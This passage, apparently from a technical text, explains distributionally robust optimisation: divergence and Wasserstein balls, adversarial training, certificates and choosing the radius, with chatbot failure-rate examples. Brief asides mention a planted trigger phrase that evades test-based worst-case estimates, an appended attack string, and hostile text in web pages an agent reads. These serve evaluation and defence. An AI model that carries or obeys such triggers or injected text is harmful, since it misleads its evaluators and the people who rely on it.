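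Ranking systems by their worst case over an f-divergence ball can favour the wrong one. Suppose chatbot C fails on 0.2 percent of prompts of every kind, while chatbot D fails on only 0.1 percent of prompts overall, all of them questions about medicine doses. If such questions make up 0.2 percent of prompts, D gets half of them wrong. The chi-squared worst case at ρ = 1 is 4.7 percent for C and 3.3 percent for D, so the robust criterion selects D, which might be the worse choice for a hospital, where dose questions are more common. C looks bad because the ball includes distributions that put extra weight on exactly the scattered prompts it fails, although no realistic change in use would do so.

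Hu and colleagues propose allowing only reweightings of whole groups of examples, with the mix inside each group held fixed. For a chi-squared ball with a moderate ρ, the worst-case error rate is the average error rate plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. If dose questions form one group and all other prompts the other, the worst case at ρ = 1 is 0.2 percent for C and 2.3 percent for D, so C does better. The designer has to name the groups in advance, which requires some idea of which shifts are likely.

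### When the robust objective does change the choice

With graded losses, the robust objective can rank a system as better despite its higher average loss, as it does with system B at all but tiny radii. In an evaluation that uses an f-divergence ball, grading how harmful each failure is should therefore come before working on which ball to use.

Language models allow another kind of graded loss, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose C fails at random, with a 0.2 percent chance on every prompt. If the evaluator samples one answer per prompt and records a pass or a fail, C's chi-squared worst case is still 4.7 percent. If the loss is instead the probability of failure on each prompt, every prompt has the same loss and the worst case is 0.2 percent. The second figure is more sensible if only the mix of prompts can change, but estimating it takes many answers per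 prompt.

An algorithm can't easily minimise a pass/fail loss, because a small change in θ usually leaves the loss unchanged. Developers instead train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Surrogate losses are graded, so robust training on them can produce a different model from ordinary training.

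The different model may not make fewer errors after a shift. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any function and the designer knows P exactly, robust training with the common surrogate losses has a solution that gives the same answers as the best classifier for P. With a small model the answers can differ, because it can't fit every example and the weights affect which errors it makes.

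For binary classifiers with limited capacity, Hu and colleagues show that any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle if it uses a steeper loss, which penalizes poorly classified examples more heavily. Robust training gives an example more weight as its loss grows, and multiplying the example's gradient by that weight has the same effect as steepening the loss. In the KL case the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), so the steeper loss is λ exp(ℓ/λ). Under mild conditions the steeper loss is still a surrogate for the average error rate on P, but it is more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples.

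Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball with ρ = 0.5 for robust training. Robust training gave a higher average error rate than ordinary training on all eight, for example 30.8 percent against 25.2 percent on a set of satellite images. Their theorem implies that its worst-case error rate was no lower either, although it did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss.

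Reweighting whole classes worked much better. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error rate over changes in class frequency fell from 36.6 percent with ordinary training to 22.5 percent, while the average error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. The worst-case error rate also fell, by varying amounts, on every other dataset except the satellite images. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so it doesn't measure performance under shifts that the designer didn't foresee.

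Duchi and Namkoong report a more favourable result for reweighting individual examples, which in their classification experiments improved performance on rare classes while slightly worsening it on common ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model can do better on one group, such as a rare class, while its overall error rate gets worse. The result suggests that the method sometimes helps groups nobody has labelled. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a developer who wants the benefit would need to measure it on the groups concerned.

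### Inputs missing from the data

KL and chi-squared balls can only reweight inputs that have positive probability under P. If Q gives positive probability to an input that has zero probability under P, the density ratio at that input is infinite. Because t log t and (t − 1)² grow faster than t, the divergence is also infinite, so Q is outside every ball of finite radius.

If P is the sample, this means a test with no failures has a worst-case failure rate of zero, whatever the radius. If a trigger phrase planted in a model makes it misbehave but never occurs in the data, the worst-case rate would not include that misbehavior either.

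P can also be a model of the whole population of prompts, in which case almost any text has some tiny probability. KL and chi-squared balls then include very different shifts. Raising the frequency of a kind of prompt from one in a trillion to 1 percent gives a KL divergence of about 0.22 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. A moderate KL ball therefore includes some extreme shifts, but their effect on the worst case depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

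Total variation does allow new inputs, which add a finite amount to the divergence because ½|t − 1| grows only in proportion to t. Kuhn and colleagues warn that much of the literature adds a separate rule that excludes new inputs, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

A related set comes from Huber's contamination model in robust statistics. It contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution at all. In words, an unknown fraction ε of future inputs may be anything. The worst case is

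(1 − ε)·E_P[L] + ε · (the largest possible loss).

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares this set with its reverse, in which nature deletes a fraction ε of P instead of adding to it. Nature deletes the inputs with the lowest losses, so the result is CVaR at a tail fraction of 1 − ε. A total-variation ball of radius ε allows both adding and deleting. If system A's loss is at most 50 on every input, the figures for ε = 5 percent are as follows.

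| Set | What nature may do | A's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse contamination | delete the best 5% | 0.62 |
| Huber contamination | replace 5% with anything | 3.06 |
| Total variation | delete the best 5% and add anything in its place | 3.09 |

The assumed maximum loss of 50 accounts for nearly all of the last two figures. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for every system and every positive ε, so the objective can't distinguish between systems. A bounded grading scale keeps the worst case finite, but if the largest loss is the same for every candidate system, Huber contamination ranks them only by their average loss.

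Chen and colleagues try to repair this by limiting where the new inputs can lie. ("Credal set" is the name for a convex, closed set of plausible distributions in the theory of imprecise probability.) Their method splits the data in two. One part defines a score that measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data, for instance with an ellipsoid or a box. The other part sets a cutoff on the score, so that with confidence 1 − δ the region inside it, called the bulk, contains at least a fraction 1 − γ of the true distribution. Contamination can then take any form inside the bulk, and the worst case is

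(1 − ε)·(average loss in the bulk) + ε·(largest loss in the bulk).

This is finite for common losses, and standard solvers can minimise it efficiently for several of them. Chen and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem with heavy-tailed demand, on California house prices and on classifying online comments. They report that it performed better on new data and took less time to solve than classical DRO methods.

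The repair is less convincing for rare catastrophes. The method bounds the loss outside the bulk separately, by assuming a limit on a moment of the loss, and sparse data provide little evidence about such a limit. Making the bulk cover nearly everything also takes a great deal of data. The smallest γ the method can certify with m examples in the second part is √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). At 95 percent confidence, this is 4.3 percent for 1,000 examples, and reaching 0.1 percent takes about 1.8 million.

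## Choosing a set of moved distributions: Wasserstein balls

A user's misspelling may well produce an input that no test set contains. A Wasserstein ball around the sample is defined by how much probability moves and how far, so the misspelling counts as a small shift and bizarre text as a large one. An f-divergence ball either excludes both inputs or admits both on the same terms, because f-divergences don't depend on the distance between inputs.

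The designer first picks a ground cost c(z, x) for moving one unit of probability from input x to input z, with c(x, x) = 0. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each input to each other input to turn P into Q. The Wasserstein distance from P to Q is the smallest total cost of any such plan, and the ball of radius ρ around P contains every Q whose distance from P is at most ρ.

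Suppose a chatbot only receives queries with zero, one or three misspelled words, and the ground cost is the difference in the number of misspelled words.

| Misspelled words | Share under P | Share under Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 5 |

One plan moves 0.1 of the probability from zero misspellings to one and 0.2 from zero to three. Multiplying each amount by the distance it moves gives a total of 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7. No plan has a smaller total, because at least 0.3 of the probability has to cross the gap of length 1 between zero and one, and at least 0.2 has to cross the gap of length 2 between one and three, which adds up to 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. So the distance is 0.7, or 0.7 extra misspelled words per query on average.

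*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* uses a photograph from a device that loses some contrast to illustrate why distance matters. When the images are compared by their histograms of grey levels, the KL divergence from the observed image is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for a version too dark to make out. Any KL ball around the observed image that includes the true image therefore also includes the dark one. Wasserstein distance correctly places the true image closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

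Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that if inputs vary continuously, a KL ball around a sample contains the true distribution with probability zero. A Wasserstein ball contains it with high confidence if the radius is large enough for the sample size.

### An adversary who pays for each move

The average loss under P in the table is 1.3. If nature can move probability by an average distance of at most ρ = 0.3, it should choose the moves that add the most loss per unit of distance. Going from one misspelling to three adds 4 over a distance of 2, or 2 per word. Going from zero to three adds about 1.67 per word, and going from zero to one adds only 1. Nature therefore moves 15 percent of the probability from one misspelling to three, which uses the full distance allowed and raises the average loss to 1.3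 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.9.

With realistic inputs nobody can list all the moves, but the problem again reduces to one unknown, a price γ:

worst case = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(x)] }, where φ_γ(x) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, x) }.

The easier half of the proof shows that every γ gives an upper bound on the worst case. By the definition of φ_γ, ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(x) + γ·c(z, x) for every x and z. For any distribution Q inside the ball, averaging this inequality over a plan that turns P into Q at a cost of at most ρ gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[φ_γ(x)] + γρ. The harder half shows that the smallest of these upper bounds equals the worst case. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves this under mild continuity conditions on the loss and the cost. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar result a few days later.

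The formula describes an adversary who considers each data point separately and moves it if the extra loss exceeds the penalty for the move, which γ sets. In the example, γ = 1.5 gives a bound of 2.3 and γ = 3 gives 2.2, while γ = 2 gives 1.9, the worst case found above. At γ = 2, the extra loss from moving a query from one misspelling to three exactly equals the penalty, so the adversary can move half of those queries and leave the other half. Gao and Kleywegt show more generally that, with n data points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each point as a whole except for at most one, which it splits in two.

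Earlier methods for solving the full training problem relied on global optimisation and could miss the solution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned the worst case into a finite convex programme, and in several cases a linear programme, for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the input. Neural network losses don't generally have this form.

With pass/fail losses, a Wasserstein ball can reverse a ranking by average failure rate, which no f-divergence ball can do. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1 percent of prompts, and all its other prompts are at least ten word changes away from a failing one. Another fails on only 0.5 percent, but a further 5 percent of prompts would fail if a single word changed. If the ball allows an average of 0.02 word changes per prompt, the worst-case failure rate is at most 1.2 percent for the first chatbot and 2.5 percent for the second.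 Blanchet and Murthy show more generally that, for continuous inputs, the worst-case failure probability equals the probability under P of an enlarged failure region that also includes near misses.

This seems to be an advantage for safety work, where a near miss is a warning. But the distances are hard to measure. The failure that a search finds close to a given prompt may not be the nearest one, so the true worst case may be higher than the search suggests.

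### Lipschitz losses and familiar penalties

A loss is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the loss by more than K·d. At a price of γ = K no move is profitable, so φ_γ(x) is just ℓ(x), and the dual gives

worst case ≤ E_P[ℓ] + K·ρ.

In the misspelling example, K is 2, and at ρ = 0.3 the bound of 1.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.9 is exact. At ρ = 0.9, all the queries with one misspelling have already been moved, and the remaining moves raise the loss less per unit of distance, so the worst case is 3.0, slightly below the bound of 3.1.

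Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is always exact when the loss is convex in the input and any point in space is a possible input. Usually no distribution then attains this worst case, and nature can only approach it by moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability farther and farther. With ρ = 0.3, it can move one input in a thousand by a distance of 300, or one in a million by 300,000. A designer who knows that inputs stay within some range should exclude such moves. The loss also mustn't grow faster than the ground cost, or the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. With squared error, for example, the ground cost must grow at least as fast as the square of the distance.

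The bound explains why some standard training techniques work. For a linear classifier with weights θ, a label y of 1 or −1, and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx)), if only x can move and distance is Euclidean, K is the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖. Robust training then minimises the average loss plus ρ‖θ‖, which is an ordinary penalty on large weights. If distance is instead the largest change in any single feature, the penalty becomes ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. In both cases the strength of the penalty is the radius ρ, so the designer can interpret it as how far the distribution may move, rather than as just a number to tune.

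Neural networks are harder. Computing K exactly can be intractable even for some convex losses, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. For small shifts there is a substitute. If the radius limits the root-mean-square distance moved, and the loss is smooth enough, the worst case is approximately

E_P[ℓ] + ρ·√(E_P[‖∇ℓ‖²]),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Penalising input gradients is therefore approximately robust training over a small Wasserstein ball. The approximation uses only the slope at the data points, so it can miss a cliff a short distance away.

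### Adversarial training as a special case

The budget so far is an average, which lets nature leave 99 inputs alone and spend everything on the hundredth. A different set, the ∞-Wasserstein ball, limits every single move to a distance r. Kuhn and colleagues show that its worst case is

E_P[ max of ℓ(z) over all z within distance r of x ].

In the example with r = 2, the error-free queries can reach only one misspelling, and all the others can reach three, so the worst case is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0.

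This is the objective of adversarial training, a method first developed for image recognition. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. The developer therefore perturbs each training image within a fixed limit to raise the network's loss, and trains on the perturbed image. The fast gradient method takes one step in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and projected gradient methods take several. Neither method is sure to find the worst perturbation when the network is deep, so a low loss after adversarial training doesn't guarantee a low loss under the worst perturbation.

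Kuhn and colleagues also consider a set that combines this one with contamination. Every input may move by up to r, and a fraction r of the probability may go anywhere. The worst-case expected loss is r times the largest possible loss, plus 1 − r times the CVaR of the adversarial loss at a tail fraction of 1 − r. This set suits a developer who expects small errors everywhere and a few inputs of a completely new kind, but it is useful only if the largest loss is known.

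### A certificate for adversarial training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, looked for a version of adversarial training in which the adversary's search provably succeeds. They fix the penalty γ rather than the radius, and minimise the average of φ_γ over the training data. The radius is then however far the adversary moves the distribution under that penalty.

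The adversary maximises ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, x) over z, which is easy when γ is large enough. Suppose the ground cost c is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L in any direction, while the cost term curves downwards by γ. If γ is greater than L, the sum curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, which simple hill climbing finds quickly. For instance, if ℓ(z) = sin z, then L is 1. There is one peak at γ = 2, but there can be several at γ = 0.1, and hill climbing may stop at the wrong one. A large γ also keeps the perturbations small, so the method is tractable only for modest robustness.

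Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a training example x.
2. Climb from x towards the peak of ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, x), which took 15 gradient steps in the experiments.
3. Update the parameters θ to reduce the loss at the perturbed example.

Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. The network also has to be smooth. The common ReLU activation has a kink at zero, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. They therefore used ELU, a smooth alternative.

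The certificate comes straight from the dual. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, the worst-case loss over a ball of any radius ρ around the true distribution is at most

γρ + (average of φ_γ over the training data) + (an error term that shrinks as 1/√n).

The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations the adversary actually made. It has two weak points. The first is its error term, which depends on how many different functions the network can represent. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate. A developer can avoid the term by applying the dual directly to a test set, but that only certifies shifts of those test examples. The second weak point is the computation of φ_γ. If hill climbing stops at a lower peak, the computed value is too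 small and the bound may be false.

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks trained with each of the five methods, including ordinary training, classified at least 99 percent of the unperturbed test digits correctly. Under attack, every adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one, and the new method did best against small perturbations. The single-peak condition held for 98 percent of the training images, so the guarantee was not complete. When the experimenters halved γ to allow larger perturbations, the condition failed for over 10 percent of the images and the methods became harder to tell apart. Against large attacks, the new method did worse than networks trained on attacks that could change every pixel by up to a set amount.

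Another experiment tested shifts of a different kind from the perturbations used in training. An agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulator, and during robust training an adversary nudged each state towards lower reward. The experimenters then changed the physics. Each episode ended after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole fell or the cart strayed too far.

| Test environment | Ordinary agent, average steps | Robust agent, average steps |
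|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments, both agents reached 400 steps. The gains in the harder environments are large for a simple change in training, but the only comparison was with an agent trained without perturbations. Random perturbations might have produced some of the same gains.

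These results are older and concern small networks and a toy control problem. Later research has continued to develop the theory. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) addresses the mismatch between surrogate losses and the error rate that developers care about, and *Concave Certificates* (2026) describes a geometric framework for analysing robust risk. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) studies linear models. Since even linear regression is still being researched, useful Wasserstein certificates for the largest networks are probably some way off. Language models pose a further obstacle because text is discrete, so there is no smooth path from one prompt to another.

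### What counts as a small shift in text

Two images separated by a small Euclidean distance usually look the same to a person. Text has no measure that works as well. Three candidates are edit distance, embedding distance and difference in meaning. Edit distance counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Embedding distance is the distance between the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the texts, and texts on the same topic tend to have similar lists.

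| Pair of prompts | Words edited | Embedding distance | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make a bath bomb?" and "How do I make a bomb?" | 1 | depends on the model | large |
| "How do I spot a phishing email?" and "How do I write a phishing email?" | 1 | probably small | large |
| "How do I make a bomb?" and "What are the steps for building an explosive device?" | 9 | probably small | almost none |

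The first two pairs each put a harmless prompt next to a dangerous one. This is a problem if the prompt keeps its original label when nature moves it. Sinha and colleagues set an infinite cost on changing the label, so a slightly smudged 8 must still count as an 8. If a developer did the same with prompts under edit distance, the bomb question would get the bath-bomb question's label, "answer helpfully", and robust training would push the model to answer it. Moves in the other direction would teach the model to refuse people who want to make bath bombs.

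Regrading avoids this. If a judge gives the model's response to the moved prompt a new score, the set can reasonably contain a dangerous prompt one word away from a harmless one, because a user might well type it. Edit distance is then a usable cost, whereas fixed labels need a cost based on meaning.

Nobody has a formula for meaning, but a developer can approximate it by generating paraphrases of each prompt and letting the adversary choose among them. This covers only the rewordings that the generator produces. Embeddings are easier to work with because they are continuous, so the adversary can use gradient ascent to increase the loss, as it does with images. But most points near an embedding don't correspond to any text, so the adversary may choose inputs that no user could send, and the resulting bound can be very loose.

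The ground cost also determines how often nature can use a given attack. Suppose nature can edit an average of 0.1 words per prompt for system A, which has an average loss of 0.59. If appending a certain 20-word string to a harmless prompt reliably causes a loss of 50, nature can do this to one prompt in 200, which raises the expected loss to 0.84. If changing a single word has the same effect, nature can do it to one prompt in ten, and the expected loss is 5.59. Under a cost based on meaning, appending the 20-word string might have a cost near zero, because the user's request hasn't changed.

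A designer can also use the transport cost to specify which parts of the input can change. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for altering anything outside a small region of an image. For an AI agent that reads web pages, the designer could similarly set an infinite cost for changing the developer's instructions and a low cost for changing the text of the pages, which strangers can write.

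## Setting the radius

The ground cost determines how much each change to the distribution counts toward the radius, and the radius limits the total change. A radius that allows for sampling error should shrink as data accumulate, but one that allows for changes in the world between testing and deployment should not.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2 percent of its test prompts. The chi-squared formula p + √(ρp(1 − p)) gives these worst-case failure rates:

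| Radius ρ | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.706/n | 2.2% | 2.02% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |

A radius of 2.706/n reproduces the ordinary one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit, because that limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate and 1.645 squared is 2.706. This radius accounts only for random sampling error in the test prompts. A radius of 0.1 allows failing prompts to become about 3.2 times as common, however many tests the developer runs. Someone has to choose the 0.1, because no statistical formula produces it.

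Readers of DRO papers need to check whether a guarantee requires the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most published bounds do. Under such a bound, DRO protects against overfitting, and a developer who relies on it can't also claim protection against a large shift.

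### Radii for sampling error

The most demanding approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case expected loss over the ball then bounds the true expected loss of every system at once, including one trained on the same data. For Wasserstein balls, the standard rate comes from Fournier and Guillin (2015). When each input is a list of d numbers, with d greater than 2, and the distribution has light tails, the radius can shrink no faster than n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times for ten numbers and about 10^30 times for an embedding of 100 numbers. The radius also depends on constants determined by the tails of the true distribution, which the designer doesn't know.

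A ball can give a valid bound without containing the true distribution, as the 2.706/n ball does. If the 10,000 prompts fall into 1,000 topics, a chi-squared ball needs a radius of about 0.106 to contain the true proportions of all the topics with 90 percent confidence. If the chatbot fails on every prompt in some topics and on none in the others, this radius gives a worst case of 6.6 percent. The 2.706/n ball still gives a valid confidence limit of 2.2 percent, because most errors in the estimated proportions have little effect on the failure rate.

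Several groups have used this idea to avoid the n^(−1/d) rate, as Li and colleagues recount. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best parameters as the true one, so a Wasserstein radius proportional to n^(−1/2) is enough. Lam (2019) and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, calibrate f-divergence balls so that the worst case matches a classical confidence limit on the loss, as 2.706/n does. These are large-sample results. Gao (2023) measured how complex the family of candidate models is near the best one, and so obtained finite-sample guarantees that do not deteriorate with dimension. Azizian and co-authors (2023) extended dimension-free guarantees to radii that do not shrink to zero as n grows, which also leaves room for some real distribution shift.

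A smaller radius gives a narrower guarantee. The 2.2 percent limit holds for one chatbot that the developer chose before the test. Suppose the developer instead tests 1,000 candidates on the same prompts and wants limits that hold for all of them with 95 percent confidence. A simple correction raises the radius to about 15.1/n, and the limit for a candidate with a 2 percent failure rate becomes 2.5 percent. Training selects from far more candidates, so developers usually calculate the final limit on fresh data.

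*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) makes the same distinction between a radius that covers the distribution and one that only makes the bound on the loss valid. The second radius is never larger than the first, but it depends on the loss and on the decisions allowed, so a developer who changes how harm is graded would have to recalculate it.

#### What coverage costs

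A larger ball also moves the trained system away from the one that is best on average. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, measured this effect in a simulation accompanying their work on preference tuning. They simulated 15 groups of users with different preferences and trained a 12-parameter model against a chi-squared ball over the group proportions, varying only the radius. One schedule set the radius to a chi-squared quantile divided by n, with the quantile chosen to give 50, 90 or 95 percent coverage. Another shrank the radius much faster, in proportion to n^(−2).

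The calibrated radii achieved roughly the intended coverage at every sample size. The parameter error fell at a rate close to n^(−1/4), so halving it took about 16 times as much data. With the faster schedule, the error fell at close to the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it took about four times as much data, but the ball soon failed to cover the true proportions. With 16,000 examples, the 90 and 95 percent radii were near the point where further coverage began to raise the worst-case loss much more steeply.

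Sahu and Wells conclude that coverage and the fastest rate are incompatible. Their experiment supports this for their simulator, but the slow rate may not be inevitable, because a radius of c/n adds a penalty proportional to n^(−1/2) under the formula μ + √(ρσ²), and in a smooth problem this should shift the best parameters by the same order. They say they used a simulator because nobody knows the true proportions or the best parameters for a real language model, so nobody can check the coverage. Every test concerned the population that supplied the data, so the coverage they measured is protection against sampling error only.

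#### Conformal prediction as an alternative

Conformal prediction uses scores on past cases to set a threshold that a new case's score will stay below with a stated probability. When the score is a loss, the threshold is an upper limit on VaR. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares conformal prediction with Wasserstein DRO as ways to set this limit. Both start from the sample quantile and add a margin, conformal prediction by moving to a higher quantile and Wasserstein DRO by adding an amount set by the radius.

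System A's 100 responses have 90 losses of 0, nine of 1 and one of 50, so the 95th-smallest loss is 1. The conformal method sets a threshold that at least 95 percent of future losses should stay within. For 95 percent confidence in that threshold, it uses the 99th-smallest loss, which is also 1. For 99 percent confidence, it has to use the largest loss, so the threshold jumps to 50. Long and colleagues find this weakness wherever scores in the upper tail are sparse. A well-chosen DRO radius can avoid the jump, but certifying that radius requires knowledge of the unknown distribution, which the conformal method does not need.

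The DRO threshold also holds for every distribution in the ball. Conformal methods can cover shifts too, but Long and colleagues' version needs a known limit on the distance between the calibration and test distributions. Switching to conformal prediction therefore still requires saying how large a shift might be.

### Radii for a changed world

Past shifts are the most direct evidence of how large future ones will be. A developer can measure the distance between each month's queries and the next month's, or between one hospital's records and another's, and set the radius to the largest distance or a high quantile. This assumes that the next shift will be of the same kind as the earlier ones. If all the shifts are exchangeable, meaning that any order is equally likely, the largest of 19 past shifts will be at least as large as the next one with 95 percent probability. For 99 percent, the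 developer needs 99 past shifts, which is more than eight years of monthly data, and few AI products have been in use that long without major changes.

Sampling noise is easy to mistake for drift. Two samples from the same source are some distance apart, and in high dimensions this distance can be larger than the real change. Measuring the distance between two random halves of one month's data shows how much of the measured shift is noise. Another mistake is to measure the shift at one level and apply the radius at another. If the share of medical questions rises from 2 to 5 percent, programming falls from 50 to 40 and everything else rises from 48 to 55, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.075. That figure ignores changes within each topic, so it justifies a ball that reweights the three topics but not individual prompts.

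A developer can choose the radius without measuring distances between distributions by validating on held-out domains. The developer trains with several radii on all domains except one, such as one hospital or one language, and checks which radius gives the lowest loss on that domain. Repeating this with each domain left out in turn makes the choice less dependent on any one of them. The procedure assumes that deployment will differ from the training data in roughly the way the held-out domains do. With only four or five domains, chance may strongly affect which radius performs best. The radius is chosen only because it performed best, so the developer has no estimate of the probability that it covers the next shift. The developer also needs another untouched domain to measure the final system fairly.

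#### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable result and looks for the smallest shift that would produce it. The term comes from banking, where the unacceptable result is usually the failure of the bank. For a trained model, the test has four steps:

1. Choose the highest expected loss that would be tolerable.
2. Increase the radius until the worst case reaches that tolerance.
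3. Examine the worst distribution at that radius to see which inputs became more common.
4. Ask people who know the application whether that could happen.

For a chi-squared ball, the worst-case expected loss reaches a tolerance τ at a radius of (τ − μ)²/σ², as long as no weight becomes negative. For the chatbot with a 2 percent failure rate, the worst-case failure rate reaches a tolerance of 5 percent at a radius of 0.046, when failing prompts are 2.5 times as common.

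Hardly anyone can judge whether a chi-squared radius of 0.1 is plausible, so the result is most useful when it refers to something people recognise. Chatbot D, from the earlier comparison, gets half of its questions about medicine doses wrong and fails on nothing else. Its failure rate would reach 1 percent if dose questions made up 2 percent of its prompts, ten times their share in the test. A hospital manager can say immediately whether that share is plausible.

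Unlike the other procedures, a reverse stress test makes no assumption about how large future shifts will be. People make that judgement in step 4, and they may overlook a shift nobody has seen. The test also needs failures in the sample, because chi-squared and KL balls can only reweight examples already in it.

#### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, which Long and co-authors proposed in 2023, turns a similar idea into a training objective. The designer chooses a reference level of loss τ, and the method looks for the system with the smallest k for which

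E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · (distance from P to Q)

holds for every distribution Q. The number k is called the fragility. It limits how fast the loss can rise above τ as the shift grows, so the designer does not have to state a largest shift. In the earlier misspelling example, the average loss was 1.3. If τ is 1.3, the fragility is 2 per misspelled word, because the loss can rise that fast at first. If the designer accepts τ = 1.9, the fragility falls to about 1.48. The method assumes that the chosen distance is a fair measure of how bad a shift is, since it tolerates more loss the farther away a distribution lies.

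Li and colleagues compared robust satisficing with DRO and with ordinary training, using the loss in the new environment beyond that of the best possible system there. Their bound for DRO is

L · (distance from the ball to the new distribution) + (a penalty that grows with the radius) + (a remainder that does not depend on the radius),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For ordinary training, the first term uses the whole distance between the old and new distributions. If L is 2 and the shift has a size of 0.5, a radius of 0.3 reduces this term from 1.0 to 0.4. Earlier bounds only got worse as the radius grew, so they could not show why a positive radius might help. In the bound for robust satisficing, the distance stays the same but the fragility k replaces L.

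These are upper bounds, and a smaller one does not prove that a system will do better. In the theory and in simulated stock-ordering problems, however, DRO did better when the designer knew the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing could do better when the designer knew the direction but had greatly underestimated the size. That makes sense, because DRO ignores distributions outside its ball, while robust satisficing limits the growth in loss at every distance.

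Li and colleagues also simulated a network of sites that order stock before demand is known and can later move it between sites or place emergency orders. Demand rose by an uncertain amount. When early stock was cheap and the designer had greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing led to lower total costs than DRO. Its advantage narrowed as early stock became more expensive, and DRO had lower costs once the designer had overestimated the rise. A rough analogy in AI is a developer who knows that use by beginners will increase but not by how much, though evidence from logistics supports the analogy only weakly.

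### Radii that a model predicts

If a developer can predict part of a shift, it may be better to move the centre of the ball than to enlarge it. For example, a company about to sell its chatbot to hospitals can give medical questions more weight in the reference distribution. Guo developed a general version in which one model predicts the distribution and another predicts the radius from features of the data, such as its variability.

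A conformal step then corrects the predicted radius. For each past problem where the true distance from the centre is known, it computes how far the prediction fell short, then adds a high quantile of these shortfalls to the next prediction. For 95 percent coverage with 99 past problems, it adds the 95th-smallest shortfall. The guarantee holds on average over problems, provided the next problem is exchangeable with the past ones.

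Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems, with five kinds of demand and five sample sizes. The ball was meant to contain the true distribution 95 percent of the time. It did so 91.1 percent of the time with the sample as the centre and a radius from resampling the data, and 95.5 percent of the time with a predicted centre and a conformal radius. The second rate ranged from 84 to 98 percent across combinations of demand and sample size. But the orders became worse, with the average cost above that of the best possible order rising from 0.68 to 1.22. In this kind of problem the radius changes the guaranteed cost but not the order itself, so better coverage could not improve the decision.

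Guo also tested the method when conditions changed after calibration. Each entry below is the share of 1,000 problems in which the ball contained the true distribution, judged by an approximate distance. The target was again 95 percent, and both columns use conformal radii.

| Test condition | Centre: the sample | Centre: a predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training conditions | 95.3% | 94.7% |
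| Inputs lower than any in training | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Inputs higher than any in training | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Predictive model wrong by design | 68.9% | 19.4% |

The conformal correction worked when the new problems resembled the calibration problems but could fail badly otherwise. Using a prediction as the centre made this worse, because the prediction could be wrong while the radius around it was small.

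Guo also simulated a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change in distribution partway through. A fixed radius covered the new distribution 59 percent of the time and never recovered. A radius that grew after each miss reached 94.9 percent coverage overall and recovered 123 observations after the change. This is a single simulated sequence, but it suggests that a developer with a live system should keep updating the radius. The delay is acceptable when individual errors do little harm, but a catastrophic failure may happen before the radius has grown.

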